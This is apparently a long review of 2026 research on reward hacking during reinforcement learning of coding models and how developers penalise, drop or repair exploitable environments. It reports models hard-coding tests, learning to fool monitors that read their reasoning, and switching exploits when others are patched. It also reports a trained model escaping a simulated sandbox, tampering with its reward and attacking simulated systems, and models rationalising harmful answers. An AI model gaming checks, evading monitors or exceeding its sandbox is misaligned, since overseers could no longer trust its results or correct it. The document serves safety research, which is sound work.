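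Training reinforces an exploit most strongly on hard tasks, where few attempts pass. If *k* of *K* attempts pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of √((*K* − *k*) / *k*). In a group of 16, an exploit therefore has an advantage of 1 if it is one of eight passing attempts and almost 3.9 if it is the only one.

Repairing such a task stops training from reinforcing the exploit, but does not train the policy against it. If the fixed string was the only success among the four attempts, all four rewards become 0 after the repair and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that penalizing the exploit with a sufficiently negative reward exactly reverses the update in a group like this. With rewards of −1, 0, 0 and 0, the exploit's advantage changes from +1.73 to −1.73.

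They tested this on a model that was already cheating in about a quarter of its attempts, using a reliable but resource-intensive check on about a third of the attempts that passed. Checking the groups with the fewest passes first, and giving each confirmed hack a negative reward, brought hacking to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Checking groups in random order with the same penalty left it at 36–52%. When a confirmed hack got the same reward as an ordinary failure, checking the low-pass groups first worked no better than checking at random.

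### Penalise, drop or repair

Developers who detect an exploit during training can penalise the attempt, drop the attempt or its whole task, or repair the environment. Lu, Mao and colleagues compared all three at the Chinese technology company Tencent in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026).

In the four-attempt example, penalizing the exploit by setting its reward to 0 has the same effect as repairing the task. But the two differ when the detector makes a mistake. With the penalty, an exploit the detector misses keeps its advantage, as it would under Xiaomi's online grader, and an honest fix the detector flags loses its reward.

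Lu and colleagues' method, online environment repair, leaves the flagged attempt's reward unchanged, so that update still reinforces the exploit. The system queues the environment for repair, and training continues while a larger model, Qwen3-32B, writes a patch for later steps.

Five detectors decide which environments need repair. The first four check whether submitted code:

- changed the tests or their settings;
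- read data it had no reason to open;
- interfered with how the verifier compares answers or counts tests;
- gave different results in a clean sandbox.

The fifth, for tasks with very few tests, runs several passing attempts on new inputs and checks whether their outputs differ. On the Django task, an input of `My Content` would distinguish the real fix from the hardcoded string.

None of the detectors relies on the policy's written reasoning. If they did, a policy that hid its plans could keep an exploit for longer than one that reasoned candidly. The detectors also need evidence from outside the training run. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete record of training gives no advantage in detecting wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

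A patch takes effect only if it passes three gates. It must leave the instructions and existing checks intact, it must make the exploit fail, and the reference solution and earlier solutions that no detector flagged must still pass. The gates also protect against false alarms, because a patch for a correct attempt that was wrongly flagged would have to reject that attempt while accepting an equivalent reference solution. In two of the training runs, the detectors raised 448 false alarms, and the gates rejected every resulting patch.

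This protection relies on a patch affecting all correct solutions in the same way. The KernelBench patch that broke `load_inline` is a counterexample, because the reference solution still passed. Testing earlier solutions as well helps only if at least one of them uses the feature the patch breaks.

Once a patch has passed, the system tries the same change on similar repositories. Each copy has to pass the first and third gates but not the second, since those repositories may not have been exploited yet. With sharing, 11 original patches and 341 copies covered all 256 training tasks. Without it, the repair model wrote 82 patches, which covered 81 tasks.

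### What the comparison found

Lu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 8,000 honest examples and 3,000 examples of hacking, so it had seen exploits before reinforcement learning began. They then trained it for 160 steps on the 256 repositories, with 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks per step. The repositories came in eight families of 32, and each family had its own kind of weakness.

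An auditor that had no influence on the training counted the hacks. The last column shows how many of 120 new tasks the trained model solved honestly in at least one of eight attempts. The model solved 24.2% of them before reinforcement learning.

| Response | Hacking during training | New tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalty, monitor reads reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
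| Penalty, monitor reads only code | 0.25% | 39.2% |
| Penalty, based on execution | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Drop flagged tasks | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Drop flagged attempts | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair each environment separately | 0.30% | 44.2% |
| Repair and share patches | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Several responses nearly ended hacking, including simple penalties based on the same four execution detectors that triggered the repairs. Repair's main advantage was that the model learned more. The execution-based penalty gave zero reward to legitimate programs that were too slow for the clean sandbox, and penalized more than ten correct solutions for every real hack. Dropping flagged attempts avoided these wrongful penalties but left 18.2% of groups with no differences in reward to learn from.

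Penalties failed when the monitor read the policy's reasoning. After step 67, the monitor caught fewer than 1% of exploits, because the policy had learned to present them as ordinary engineering. Hiding the reasoning and the code comments from the same monitor fixed this, although the monitor then wrongly flagged 5.6% of valid solutions.

Dropping whole tasks was the worst response, largely because one false alarm was enough to remove a task. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest solutions, a task with 16 honest solutions has a 56% chance of removal each time it comes up. By step 55, the system had removed 251 of the 256 tasks, and the policy trained on the remaining five for the rest of the run.

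All the runs used a single random seed. Lu and colleagues report that the gap between 46.7% and 38.3% is statistically significant, but their test accounts for the choice of tasks, not for variation between training runs. The other runs give the gap some support. Five of the six runs with online repair solved 44–47% of the new tasks, while the penalty and filtering runs that stopped hacking solved 38–40%. The sixth repair run, in which each patch took effect 50 steps late, solved 39.2%, even though hacking stayed below 0.4%. Either the delay hurt learning in some other way or results vary by several points from run to run.

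The experiment also tested hardening tasks before training, based on what the starting policy could exploit. Repairing tasks one by one fixed only nine of 256, and hacking reached 37.2%, about the same as with no response. When the system shared those patches across tasks, it fixed 192 and hacking fell to 0.05%. The other 64 tasks remained exploitable, but hacking didn't become common on them, perhaps because the policy got too little practice hacking other tasks.

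Sharing patches therefore did far more to stop hacking than making them during training. Repair during training patched the last 64 tasks, and the model solved 46.7% of new tasks instead of 41.7%. The comparison may also understate the benefit of early hardening, since a dedicated hack agent like Xiaomi's might have found weaknesses in those 64 tasks that the starting policy couldn't exploit.

Sharing was unusually easy because the researchers had built families of tasks with the same weakness. A company's training mix is probably less uniform, as the difference between KernelBench and Terminal-Bench suggests. The repair model was eight times the size of the policy, so the experiment doesn't test whether a company could repair environments for a policy stronger than its best repair model. The tasks were Python problems that the policy answered in a single turn. Lu and colleagues say agents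 working over many turns, with databases or outside services, would need additional monitoring of the sandbox itself.

### When the only flaw is too few tests

Lu and colleagues ran a separate experiment on 32 tasks that already had isolated graders, protected tests and clean workspaces. The tasks' only weakness was that their tests covered just two or three examples. More isolation fixed none of the tasks, and 22.3% of attempts over 60 training steps were hacks.

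In one task, the policy had to write a program that computes a certain greatest common divisor for any given number. For numbers one below a power of two, the answer is the largest divisor smaller than the number. The only such numbers in the tests were 3 and 7, which are prime, so the answer for both was 1. The policy wrote a program that returned 1 for every number of this form. The program passed the tests but gives the wrong answer for 15, where the correct answer is 5.

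The first four detectors can't catch this, because the program accesses nothing it shouldn't and behaves the same in any sandbox. With those detectors alone, hacking stayed at 22.2%. Adding the fifth, which compares attempts on new inputs, led to 88 additions to the tests and reduced hacking to 2.1%. The repair model chose inputs near the limits of what the task allows and ran the reference solution to get the expected answers.

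This time, reducing hacking improved the model's skill only slightly, perhaps partly because the training run was short. The model solved 35.0% of new tasks within eight attempts whether or not the fifth detector was on, compared with 31.7% with isolation alone. Zhang similarly found that weak tests on short exercises did little damage to what a small model learned.

### Penalties from monitors

The execution-based detectors worked well as penalties partly because Lu and colleagues knew what kinds of tampering to look for. A more general monitor would be either a language model that judges each attempt or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activity. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested both as penalties in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, also on Qwen3-4B, with ten random seeds per experiment.

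In one coding environment, the policy could hack the reward by replacing the function that ran the tests. Most runs ended in hacking even when an ordinary probe or judge penalized it. These monitors had been accurate before training, but the policy learned to write answers that they misjudged.

For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Even at 70% accuracy, these worked at least as well as the real monitors, because random mistakes give the policy no pattern to exploit. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, a hack earned an average reward of 0.8, while an honest attempt earned about 1.25. A real monitor with the same accuracy can start with the same averages, but the average reward for a hack rises as the policy learns which hacks the monitor misses.

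Accuracy tests before training didn't predict which judges would stay accurate. Four judges scored about the same beforehand, but the more capable ones tended to lose less accuracy during training. Switching judges halfway through wouldn't necessarily help either. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three judges that hadn't been used to train the policy fell by 30–34%.

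Weak or infrequent penalties didn't stop hacking, while stronger ones stopped more of it but increased the policy's incentive to evade the monitor. At the strongest setting, the model gave only wrong answers in 40% of runs. Excluding flagged attempts from training instead of penalising them stopped the policy from changing its internal activity to evade the probe, but the policy could still exploit the probe's existing mistakes. Excluding attempts flagged by judges brought no benefit.

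Training on easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor. Every unmonitored run on the hardest set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on the easiest. This fits Wu and Tang's finding that policies turn to exploits when legitimate solutions get too little reward.

Wong and colleagues then combined these lessons in two other environments, using stronger judges, more sensitive thresholds and easier tasks. In one, the exploit was agreeing with patients' wrong diagnoses, and the improved judge reduced it to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the other, the exploit was inventing facts in biographies. The improved judge cut hacking there by 86 percentage points, but an improved probe cut it by only 9. An earlier study of two of the environments, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, had reported more encouraging results, with its best methods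 matching training without the loophole. Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully stopped hacking without some loss of performance, and that monitoring is "not a substitute for careful environment design".

### Repairs that come late or close only some exploits

Repairing an environment is less effective once the policy has learned to cheat. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests with three known exploits. The honest success rate rose to 49% around step 100, then fell to 12% as hacking replaced honest solutions. At about step 180, when 40% of attempts were hacks, they copied the model and continued training the copies with different verifiers.

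When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three exploits, the policy switched to the third. After another 60 steps, the remaining exploit appeared in 49–61% of attempts, depending on which one they had left open. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, hacking hardly spread to the 64 unrepaired tasks. Timing probably explains much of the difference, since Lu and colleagues had patched the other tasks before the policy learned to exploit them. They had also fully patched three-quarters of the tasks, whereas Beigi and colleagues left one exploit open in every task.

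The researchers trained another copy with a correct verifier, and its hacking rate fell from 40% to 3%. After 80 steps, they restored the flawed tests. The hacking rate returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

Lu and colleagues also tried online repair on a policy that was already hacking in 88.3% of its attempts on the training tasks. The repairs reduced this to zero within two steps. But on new tasks that nobody had repaired, 85.7% of the policy's attempts were still hacks after 80 steps. Both results support Anthropic's decision to go back to an earlier copy of Mythos Preview instead of only fixing the environments.

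### Patches that treat symptoms

Repeated repair can also fail when each patch blocks one form of an exploit and leaves its cause in place. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained models in simulations of social rules, such as those for airline ticketing, drug patents and credit cards. The policy wrote a plan in plain language, and another model simulated the outcome and scored it. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a new written rule against it to the policy's instructions. Plans that broke a rule got no reward.

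The researchers continued this for 100 rounds in five of the environments. The policy kept finding loopholes, including 65 in airline ticketing, where the system added 54 rules. Later plans often scored lower, but many used the same underlying trick, adapted to fit the wording of the new rules. In a separate test, raising the penalties for bad outcomes up to twentyfold delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many known loopholes the policy eventually found.

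Such rules can miss the cause, and air fares are an example. A ticket to a distant city with a stopover sometimes costs less than a ticket to the stopover city, so a traveller can save money by buying the longer trip and leaving early. An airline can insist on sending checked bags to the final destination, but a traveller with only hand luggage can still leave early, as one of the model's plans recommended. The saving disappears only if the airline changes its prices.

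Lu and colleagues' structural repairs act more like changes to what earns reward. Once the answers are in storage that the policy can't reach, rewording its code doesn't help it get them. Liu and colleagues kept the simulator and its scoring fixed, so a reworded plan could still produce the outcome that earned points. Their reward also encouraged the search, because a plan earned more if it beat the best score so far. On a coding task with pass-or-fail tests, an honest solution already earns full reward, so an exploit can't earn more.

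Blocking an exploit without fixing its underlying cause is sometimes enough in practice. In *Gaia2*, the style check that stopped the agent from overwhelming its judge applied to every task, and the researchers saw no further hacking of that kind in their follow-up experiments. But a new test for a coding task can have the same weakness as a written rule, since it covers one more input and the policy can still find another on which a wrong program goes unnoticed. On Lu and colleagues' 32 tasks with sparse tests, 1.9% of attempts in the last ten steps were still hacks after the 88 additions.

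## Does repairing environments produce a model that does not want to cheat?

Suppose someone has repaired the Django task, and two attempts both contain the honest fix. In the first, the policy works out what Hunwicks needs and writes it. In the second, it considers returning the fixed string but decides that a hidden test would probably catch this, so it writes the honest fix. Both attempts pass and get the same advantage, so the update reinforces both lines of reasoning. Rewards from a repaired environment therefore can't separate a policy that doesn't cheat from one that cheats only when it expects to get away with it.

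The second attempt is an example of reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) uses the term for a model that has some idea of its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) stresses that this differs from reward hacking. The boat in the racing game hacked its reward without any concept of a grader. A model that avoids hardcoding tests only because a grader would notice is reward-seeking but doesn't hack. Hardening targets reward hacking directly, and any effect it has on reward-seeking is indirect.

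The policy that relapsed in Beigi and colleagues' experiment had already learned to hack before they gave it a correct verifier. A company hopes to harden its environments early enough that its model never learns to hack. The case for hardening early rests largely on what happens to models that have learned to hack.

### Training on 80 hackable environments

The 80 environments in Anthropic's experiment came from its own training. For each one, either a model had hacked it during at least one real run or reviewers had found that a model could. After training a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on them, Anthropic put it into simulations that drew partly on the summer's security incidents. Another language model made up the response to every command, so no real system was at risk.

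The variant broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated internal and third-party systems. It was willing to tamper with its own reward function, to advise on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader, and to keep trying to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task. These behaviours don't much resemble special-casing a unit test, but they share a strong drive to score well.

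One simulation was a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face. The model got a hacking exercise that it could not complete honestly and an explicit warning that exploiting an unrelated vulnerability wouldn't count. It could get the answer only by stealing administrator credentials, uploading a malicious dataset to the simulated Hugging Face, and using a leaked token to read private data. The exploits were deliberately easy, so the test measured willingness more than skill. The variant attacked in 38% of runs (margin of error roughly 26% to 52%), while Anthropic found no attacks by any of eight production models.

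Anthropic also ran its cybersecurity simulations on a copy of the model from before the hacking training, and that copy misbehaved less. The simulations and the model's original character are therefore unlikely to explain the extra misbehavior. But the earlier copy had also had less reinforcement learning overall. Separating the effect of hacking from the effect of more reinforcement learning requires a model trained on the same tasks with the exploits closed, a control the UK AI Security Institute used in a similar experiment on open models.

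The experiment also used only hackable environments, 80 in all, whereas the April audit flagged a far smaller share of Anthropic's production mix. The experiment is strong evidence that a lot of hacking in training can make a capable model dangerous, but it provides little evidence about how much harm a few leftover exploits do among thousands of sound tasks.

A model without such training isn't necessarily safe either. The production models that never attacked the simulated Hugging Face took harmful actions in another simulation, a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a backdoored package or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Claude Opus 5 did so in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. An automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behaviour, and the models acted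 this way only when they had concluded that the situation was in some way fake, so the rates in ordinary use are presumably much lower. Still, Anthropic had screened the training environments for all these models, if imperfectly, and it doesn't regard cheating in training as the sole cause of their misbehaviour.

### Open models generalise less reliably

Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that learns to hack may also begin to misbehave in other ways. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about manipulating rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. Models that learned to hack also began to deceive and sabotage. Outsiders couldn't check how much this result depended on Anthropic's models and training software, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026)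 repeated the work with open models at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

The experiments used two Olmo and two GPT-OSS models, with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and programming problems with three planted exploits. In one setup, the prompt described the exploits and included an instruction not to use them, but all four models still learned to hack under most training settings. In another, the prompt did not mention the exploits, but the researchers had first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles, papers and blog posts that described them. In that setup, only the two Olmo models learned to hack.

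The researchers then combined several tests of misbehaviour into one score. The worst score in the second setting was 12.8%, for one run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. Most of that came from one test, which measures whether a model will frame a colleague. That run framed the colleague in 65% of cases but misbehaved in at most 5.5% of cases on each of the other three tests the researchers list for it. The other run of the same model framed the colleague in 39% of cases. Scores for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model were about 6%.

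The control runs used identical training with the exploits disabled. The larger Olmo model behaved significantly worse when it had learned to hack than in the control run. The difference was less clear for the smaller model, because its control had drifted slightly towards misbehaviour. This was only a small drift in a small model, but it happened even though those exploits didn't work.

In a third setting, which combined the invented documents with the hints, GPT-OSS-120B learned to hack and its misbehaviour score went down. The documents alone had raised the score for two of the models before any reinforcement learning, so hacking didn't cause the whole effect elsewhere either. The researchers also generally tested each model just after its hacking had peaked, which probably favours finding an effect. Hacking evidently can spread into other misbehaviour outside Anthropic's systems, but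 it does so unevenly, and nobody has established what determines whether it spreads.

### Did better environments improve newer models?

Anthropic's incidents gave it a reason to compare its models over time. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation. In early September, Anthropic concluded that the model had read the evidence selectively to justify its actions, and called this biased reasoning.

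Anthropic then built 12 scenarios that invite biased reasoning, ran each five times per model, and had another model grade the results from 1 (best) to 10. Its production models from Claude Sonnet 4 to Claude Opus 4.8 averaged between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos 5 averaged about 4, Opus 5 about 1.7, and Mythos 5.1 about 1.6. Opus 5 improved from about 4.4 to 1.7 during its reinforcement learning. Anthropic wasn't measuring biased reasoning at the time, so the improvement must be a side effect of other changes. It hypothesizes that updated training environments caused it.

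The direct test covers only part of that hypothesis. Besides repairing ordinary environments, Anthropic trains on what it calls alignment environments. In one kind, it makes a normal task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get past the obstacle. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training, which scored about 5.2, and continued training it on a wider set of these environments. The resulting model scored 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

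The comparison supports adding lessons about when to stop, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing exploits. Anthropic left early versions of these lessons out of the released Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake.

The case for repairs is more circumstantial. Anthropic gave its models coding tasks that they couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking in training is the main reason for these differences and believes that removing exploitable environments helped the newer models, but it hasn't confirmed this. The newer models also differ from Mythos 5 in other ways, including their alignment training.

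Sealing a grader can still leave rules unchecked, as some of the reasoning in Anthropic's training records also shows. Classifiers flagged mild biased reasoning in roughly 2–4% of training episodes. The most common form, at 42.1% of flagged cases, was deciding that the tests wouldn't check something. In one example, the model judged that force-quitting a program technically broke the rules, but that the grading depended only on the final state of a file. In a case like this, no one could read the answer or alter the grader, but the model noticed that the verifier didn't measure a rule in the instruction.

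These rates didn't rise during training, which suggests that the environments weren't strongly rewarding the habit. They didn't fall much in most models either.

### Reward-seeking without a particular exploit

To detect reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believes about its grader. They used a model's choice between two ways of writing Python, ordinary loops and list comprehensions (a compact one-line form). Their method works as follows:

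1. They make two copies of the model.
2. They train one copy on invented articles and textbooks according to which graders reward comprehensions while the developer prefers loops.
3. They train the other copy on matching documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often they write comprehensions.

The difference is the grader gap. If the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The conflict between the grader's and developer's preferences matters because a model that had only learned that comprehensions are popular would have no reason to follow the grader's preference over the developer's.

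Højmark and colleagues applied this to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a run without safety training. The gap tended to grow over the run, but it stayed small when they set two other authorities against each other, such as the user and the developer. The model was becoming more responsive to graders specifically, even on a matter of style, where there was nothing to exploit.

The same thing happened with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needs that tool to finish the task. The late copy's decision about whether to keep its promise depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early copy's did. A good score on an honesty test may therefore show only that the model expects the tester to reward honesty.

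The researchers checked the method on models whose habits they knew. One was a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to hack its rewards. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version. This supports the measure and also shows that learning to hack can make a model more reward-seeking.

However, the o3 result comes from one training run at one company, whose environments presumably had exploits of their own, so it doesn't show that sealed environments would have had the same effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning and didn't replicate the effect. Olmo 3 probably had much less of this training than o3, which could explain the difference, but so could something particular to OpenAI's methods.

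There is a theoretical reason to expect reward-seeking to grow even in environments where the model cannot cheat. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success, to training, with reward in place of reproductive success. In a small simulated policy trained with GRPO, a trait that did not affect the reward became more common when it tended to occur with high-quality actions and rarer when it tended to occur with poor ones.

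Take 16 attempts at a perfectly sealed coding task. In eight of them the policy thinks about what the hidden tests might check, and six of those pass. Of the other eight, two pass. The covariance between this habit and the reward is

6/16 − (8/16 × 8/16) = 0.125.

Because the covariance is positive, training makes the habit more common, even though every passing solution is honest. The correlation is plausible because a programmer who thinks about the tests may remember an unusual input. If four attempts in each half had passed, the covariance would be zero and the habit would not tend to spread. The habit also can't spread if no attempt displays it.

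The variety of tasks may also matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) gives a formal account of the pressures that make traits more or less common. It predicts that, for the same total compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Training can reinforce these strategies in every environment, but it reinforces a trick that works in one environment out of a thousand only in that one.

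In *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates. The boundary is roughly a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor. If this holds for real training, a low initial rate of reward-seeking would offer limited reassurance to a company that keeps adding new kinds of task.

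It isn't obvious that hardening environments makes a model less inclined to cheat. Hardening removes narrow tricks, so more of the reward comes from general strategies. Thinking about the grader is one such strategy, but solving the task honestly is another, and nothing in the theory implies that a model has to think about graders to do that well. Experiments are needed to show which strategy grows faster, and the results from o3 and Olmo 3 point in different directions.

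How worrying this is depends on what reward-seekers would do with more power. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that they are safer than a model that schemes towards a long-term goal, and easier to defend against, because each instance generally seeks only its own current reward and shares no goal with the others. But it also says the risk of losing control would be enormous if such models became vastly more capable than people.

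### Can character training do what clean environments cannot?

Companies also try to shape a model's motives directly through character training, which teaches it to follow a written description of good conduct, often called a constitution. If that worked well enough, a few leftover exploits might matter less, because the model would decline to use them.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. They used a constitution with five rules, including never to game an evaluation. Two other rules, a preference for certain cheeses and a preference for America, were deliberately easy to measure. They trained the model on documents about the constitution, then on answers that followed it, and finally by reinforcement learning with a judge that scored how well the model complied. The training worked on at least the easily measured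 rules, and the models almost always picked the cheeses the constitution favored.

The researchers then trained the models in hackable coding environments and measured how often they hacked on tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. In one set of these tasks, the original model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to hack, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution during this training didn't reduce the hacking.

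Some of the character training survived. The character-trained models still cheated less than the original on simple writing tasks unlike the coding environments, such as a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". But monitors caught a smaller share of their coding hacks.

A second experiment suggests why a learned rule can make misbehaviour harder to see. The researchers rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 steps, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original model. By 120 steps the rates were about equal. The character-trained models prefaced 92% of their harmful answers with an argument that their rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The original model did this for 34% of its harmful answers. Explaining the reasons for the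 rules made little difference.

This is a hard test, since the reward directly contradicted the constitution and the coding environments had been chosen for their exploits. Khursheed and colleagues didn't train a model on mostly sound environments with a few flaws, where a preference against cheating might keep it from trying an exploit often enough to learn it. But the experiment weakens the hope that good character will make environment repairs unnecessary.

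### Permitting the exploit

With inoculation prompting, developers who haven't managed to remove a flaw instead tell the model during training that it may cheat, or even ask it to, and leave the instruction out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an instruction to hardcode the solution so that the tests pass.

Their explanation is that training changes a model only as far as it needs to. If the model already hardcodes answers when asked, an instruction to do so accounts for the training examples, so training puts little pressure on the model to hardcode answers when nobody asks. Without the instruction, the same examples teach it to hardcode answers to coding tasks by default.

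Wichers and colleagues tested this in four settings in which the training examples taught a useful skill together with a bad habit. In one, the examples were maths problems in which the user's guess was always right, so a model could learn either to do the maths or to agree with the user. Asking for the bad habit during training reduced how much of it the model learned, without much loss of skill. Unrelated changes to the prompt had a much smaller effect. Prompts that produced more of the bad behaviour before training generally reduced the learned habit more when used during training, although the relation was noisy.

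All four settings used fine-tuning on fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces its own examples, and an instruction to cheat may lead it to find exploits sooner. Wichers and colleagues mention concurrent work in which inoculation during reinforcement learning reduced hacking. The Decoder reported Anthropic's finding that strict prompts against hacking made models more likely to sabotage and lie, which also fits the explanation. A model rewarded for breaking an explicit ban learns something worse about itself than one that had permission. The character-trained models may make excuses for a similar reason, since their reward also depended on breaking a rule.

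The method also sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests, and in some cases longer training weakened its effect. Developers have to know in advance which behaviour they want to prevent. For exploits that nobody has found, they could permit cheating in general terms, but a vague permission probably produces less of the specific behaviour and so may protect less.

Even where inoculation works, the exploit continues to earn reward. A policy that returns the fixed string with permission still doesn't learn to handle binary data in Django. Wichers and colleagues address what a model learns about cheating, not whether the environment teaches the task, so inoculation is better suited to addressing the flaws that remain after hardening than to replacing hardening.

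### Rewarding the model for reporting a flaw

Another proposal would give the model slightly more than full marks for a valid report that a task is hackable. OpenAI's graders and Anthropic's alignment environments already reward a model for recognising that it can't or shouldn't complete a task. Under this proposal, the model would also have to describe the exploit and demonstrate it with two nearly identical wrong solutions, of which only the one containing the exploit passes. A judge can check such a pair more easily than it can search the environment for flaws.

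The bonus alone would do little to stop hacking, and most of the benefit comes from acting on the report before the update. Suppose that among four attempts, one reports the flaw for a reward of 1.1, one exploits it for 1, and two fail with 0. With GRPO, the report gets an advantage of about +1.09 and the exploit +0.90, so the update reinforces both almost equally. If the system uses the confirmed report to set the exploit's reward to 0 before the update, the advantages become +1.73 for the report and −0.58 for the exploit.

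The proposal is untested, and it creates new ways to cheat. A model could report sound tasks as flawed and earn reward whenever the judge makes a mistake, so developers would need to include some tasks they have good reason to trust and penalize false reports. Training would also make the model better at finding exploits, a skill that less honest models or users could use for other purposes. And a reward-seeking model would report flaws as long as reporting them earned more reward than exploiting them.

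## What became of the hope for proxies that are robust in principle?

Every repair described so far starts from an exploit that somebody has found or imagined. A general solution would be a reward, or a rule for training on a flawed reward, that stays safe under strong optimisation even when nobody knows the exploits. Such a reward is almost unattainable, because Skalse and colleagues found in 2022 that a proxy is strictly unhackable only if it equals the true reward up to scaling. One line of work therefore accepts that the reward is flawed and changes the training rule.

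### Proxies that work until a policy optimises them

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the idea that designers picture ordinary behaviour and choose a proxy that tracks their goal there. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the proxy is average speed, and the two are correlated among human drivers. But a policy trained only on average speed learned to block the on-ramps. This raised the average because traffic already on the highway moved freely, while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

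The definition compares the trained policy with a reference policy, such as typical human driving. Let *P* be the proxy reward and *R* the true reward, and take averages and standard deviations (σ) over what the reference policy does. The proxy is *r*-correlated if

*r* = average of [(*P* − mean *P*) / σ_P × (*R* − mean *R*) / σ_R]

is greater than zero. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for *P* ends up with less true reward than the reference policy.

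That threshold is lenient. In the coding experiment by Lu and colleagues, the policy trained without any defence cheated in 83% of its attempts at new tasks. But it solved the task honestly in 9.5% of attempts, up from 9.1% before training, so it wasn't hacking by this definition.

The correlation says nothing about behaviour that the reference policy never shows, which is where optimisation tends to lead. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise departures from the reference policy. Let *G* be the trained policy's gain in proxy reward over the reference policy and *T* its gain in true reward, both in standard deviations. Let *D* be the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. To calculate it, divide how often the trained policy does each thing by how often the reference policy does it, average this ratio over the trained policy's behaviour, and subtract 1. They prove that

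*T* ≥ (*G* − √(1 − *r*²) × √*D*) / *r*.

Training then maximises *G* − √(1 − *r*²) × √*D*. The weaker the correlation, the heavier the penalty.

Suppose that on the Django task the reference policy writes the honest fix in 30% of attempts, returns the fixed string in 1%, and fails in 69%. The correlation between passing the tests and fixing Django is then 0.977, which gives a penalty weight of 0.215.

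| Trained policy | Proxy gain | Penalty | Score | Change in honest fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the honest fix | 1.49 | 0.33 | 1.16 | +70 points |
| Always the fixed string | 1.49 | 2.14 | −0.64 | −30 points |

Without the penalty, the two policies tie. The penalty separates them because the first policy makes a common behaviour about three times as common, while the second makes a rare one 100 times as common. The formula has no term for cheating. The policy with the best possible score, 1.17, always passes and keeps the reference policy's mix of about 97% honest fixes and 3% fixed strings, so the penalty limits the exploit but doesn't remove it.

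On a harder task, the reference policy might write the honest fix in only 1% of attempts and the fixed string in another 1%. Always fixing Django and always cheating now both score −0.07, slightly below the reference policy's score of 0. A policy that fixes Django half the time and cheats the other half scores 2.03. The method can't favor the fix over the string because a reward that counts only the fix and one that counts only the string have the same correlation with passing the tests. This is a serious weakness, since hard tasks are where exploits tend to take over first and where companies most want their models to improve.

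The penalty worked well in the simulations. In the traffic simulation, the true reward was −2,280 for the reference policy and −57,380 for a policy trained on average speed with no penalty. With the penalty, it was −1,150, close to the −930 of a policy trained directly on the true reward.

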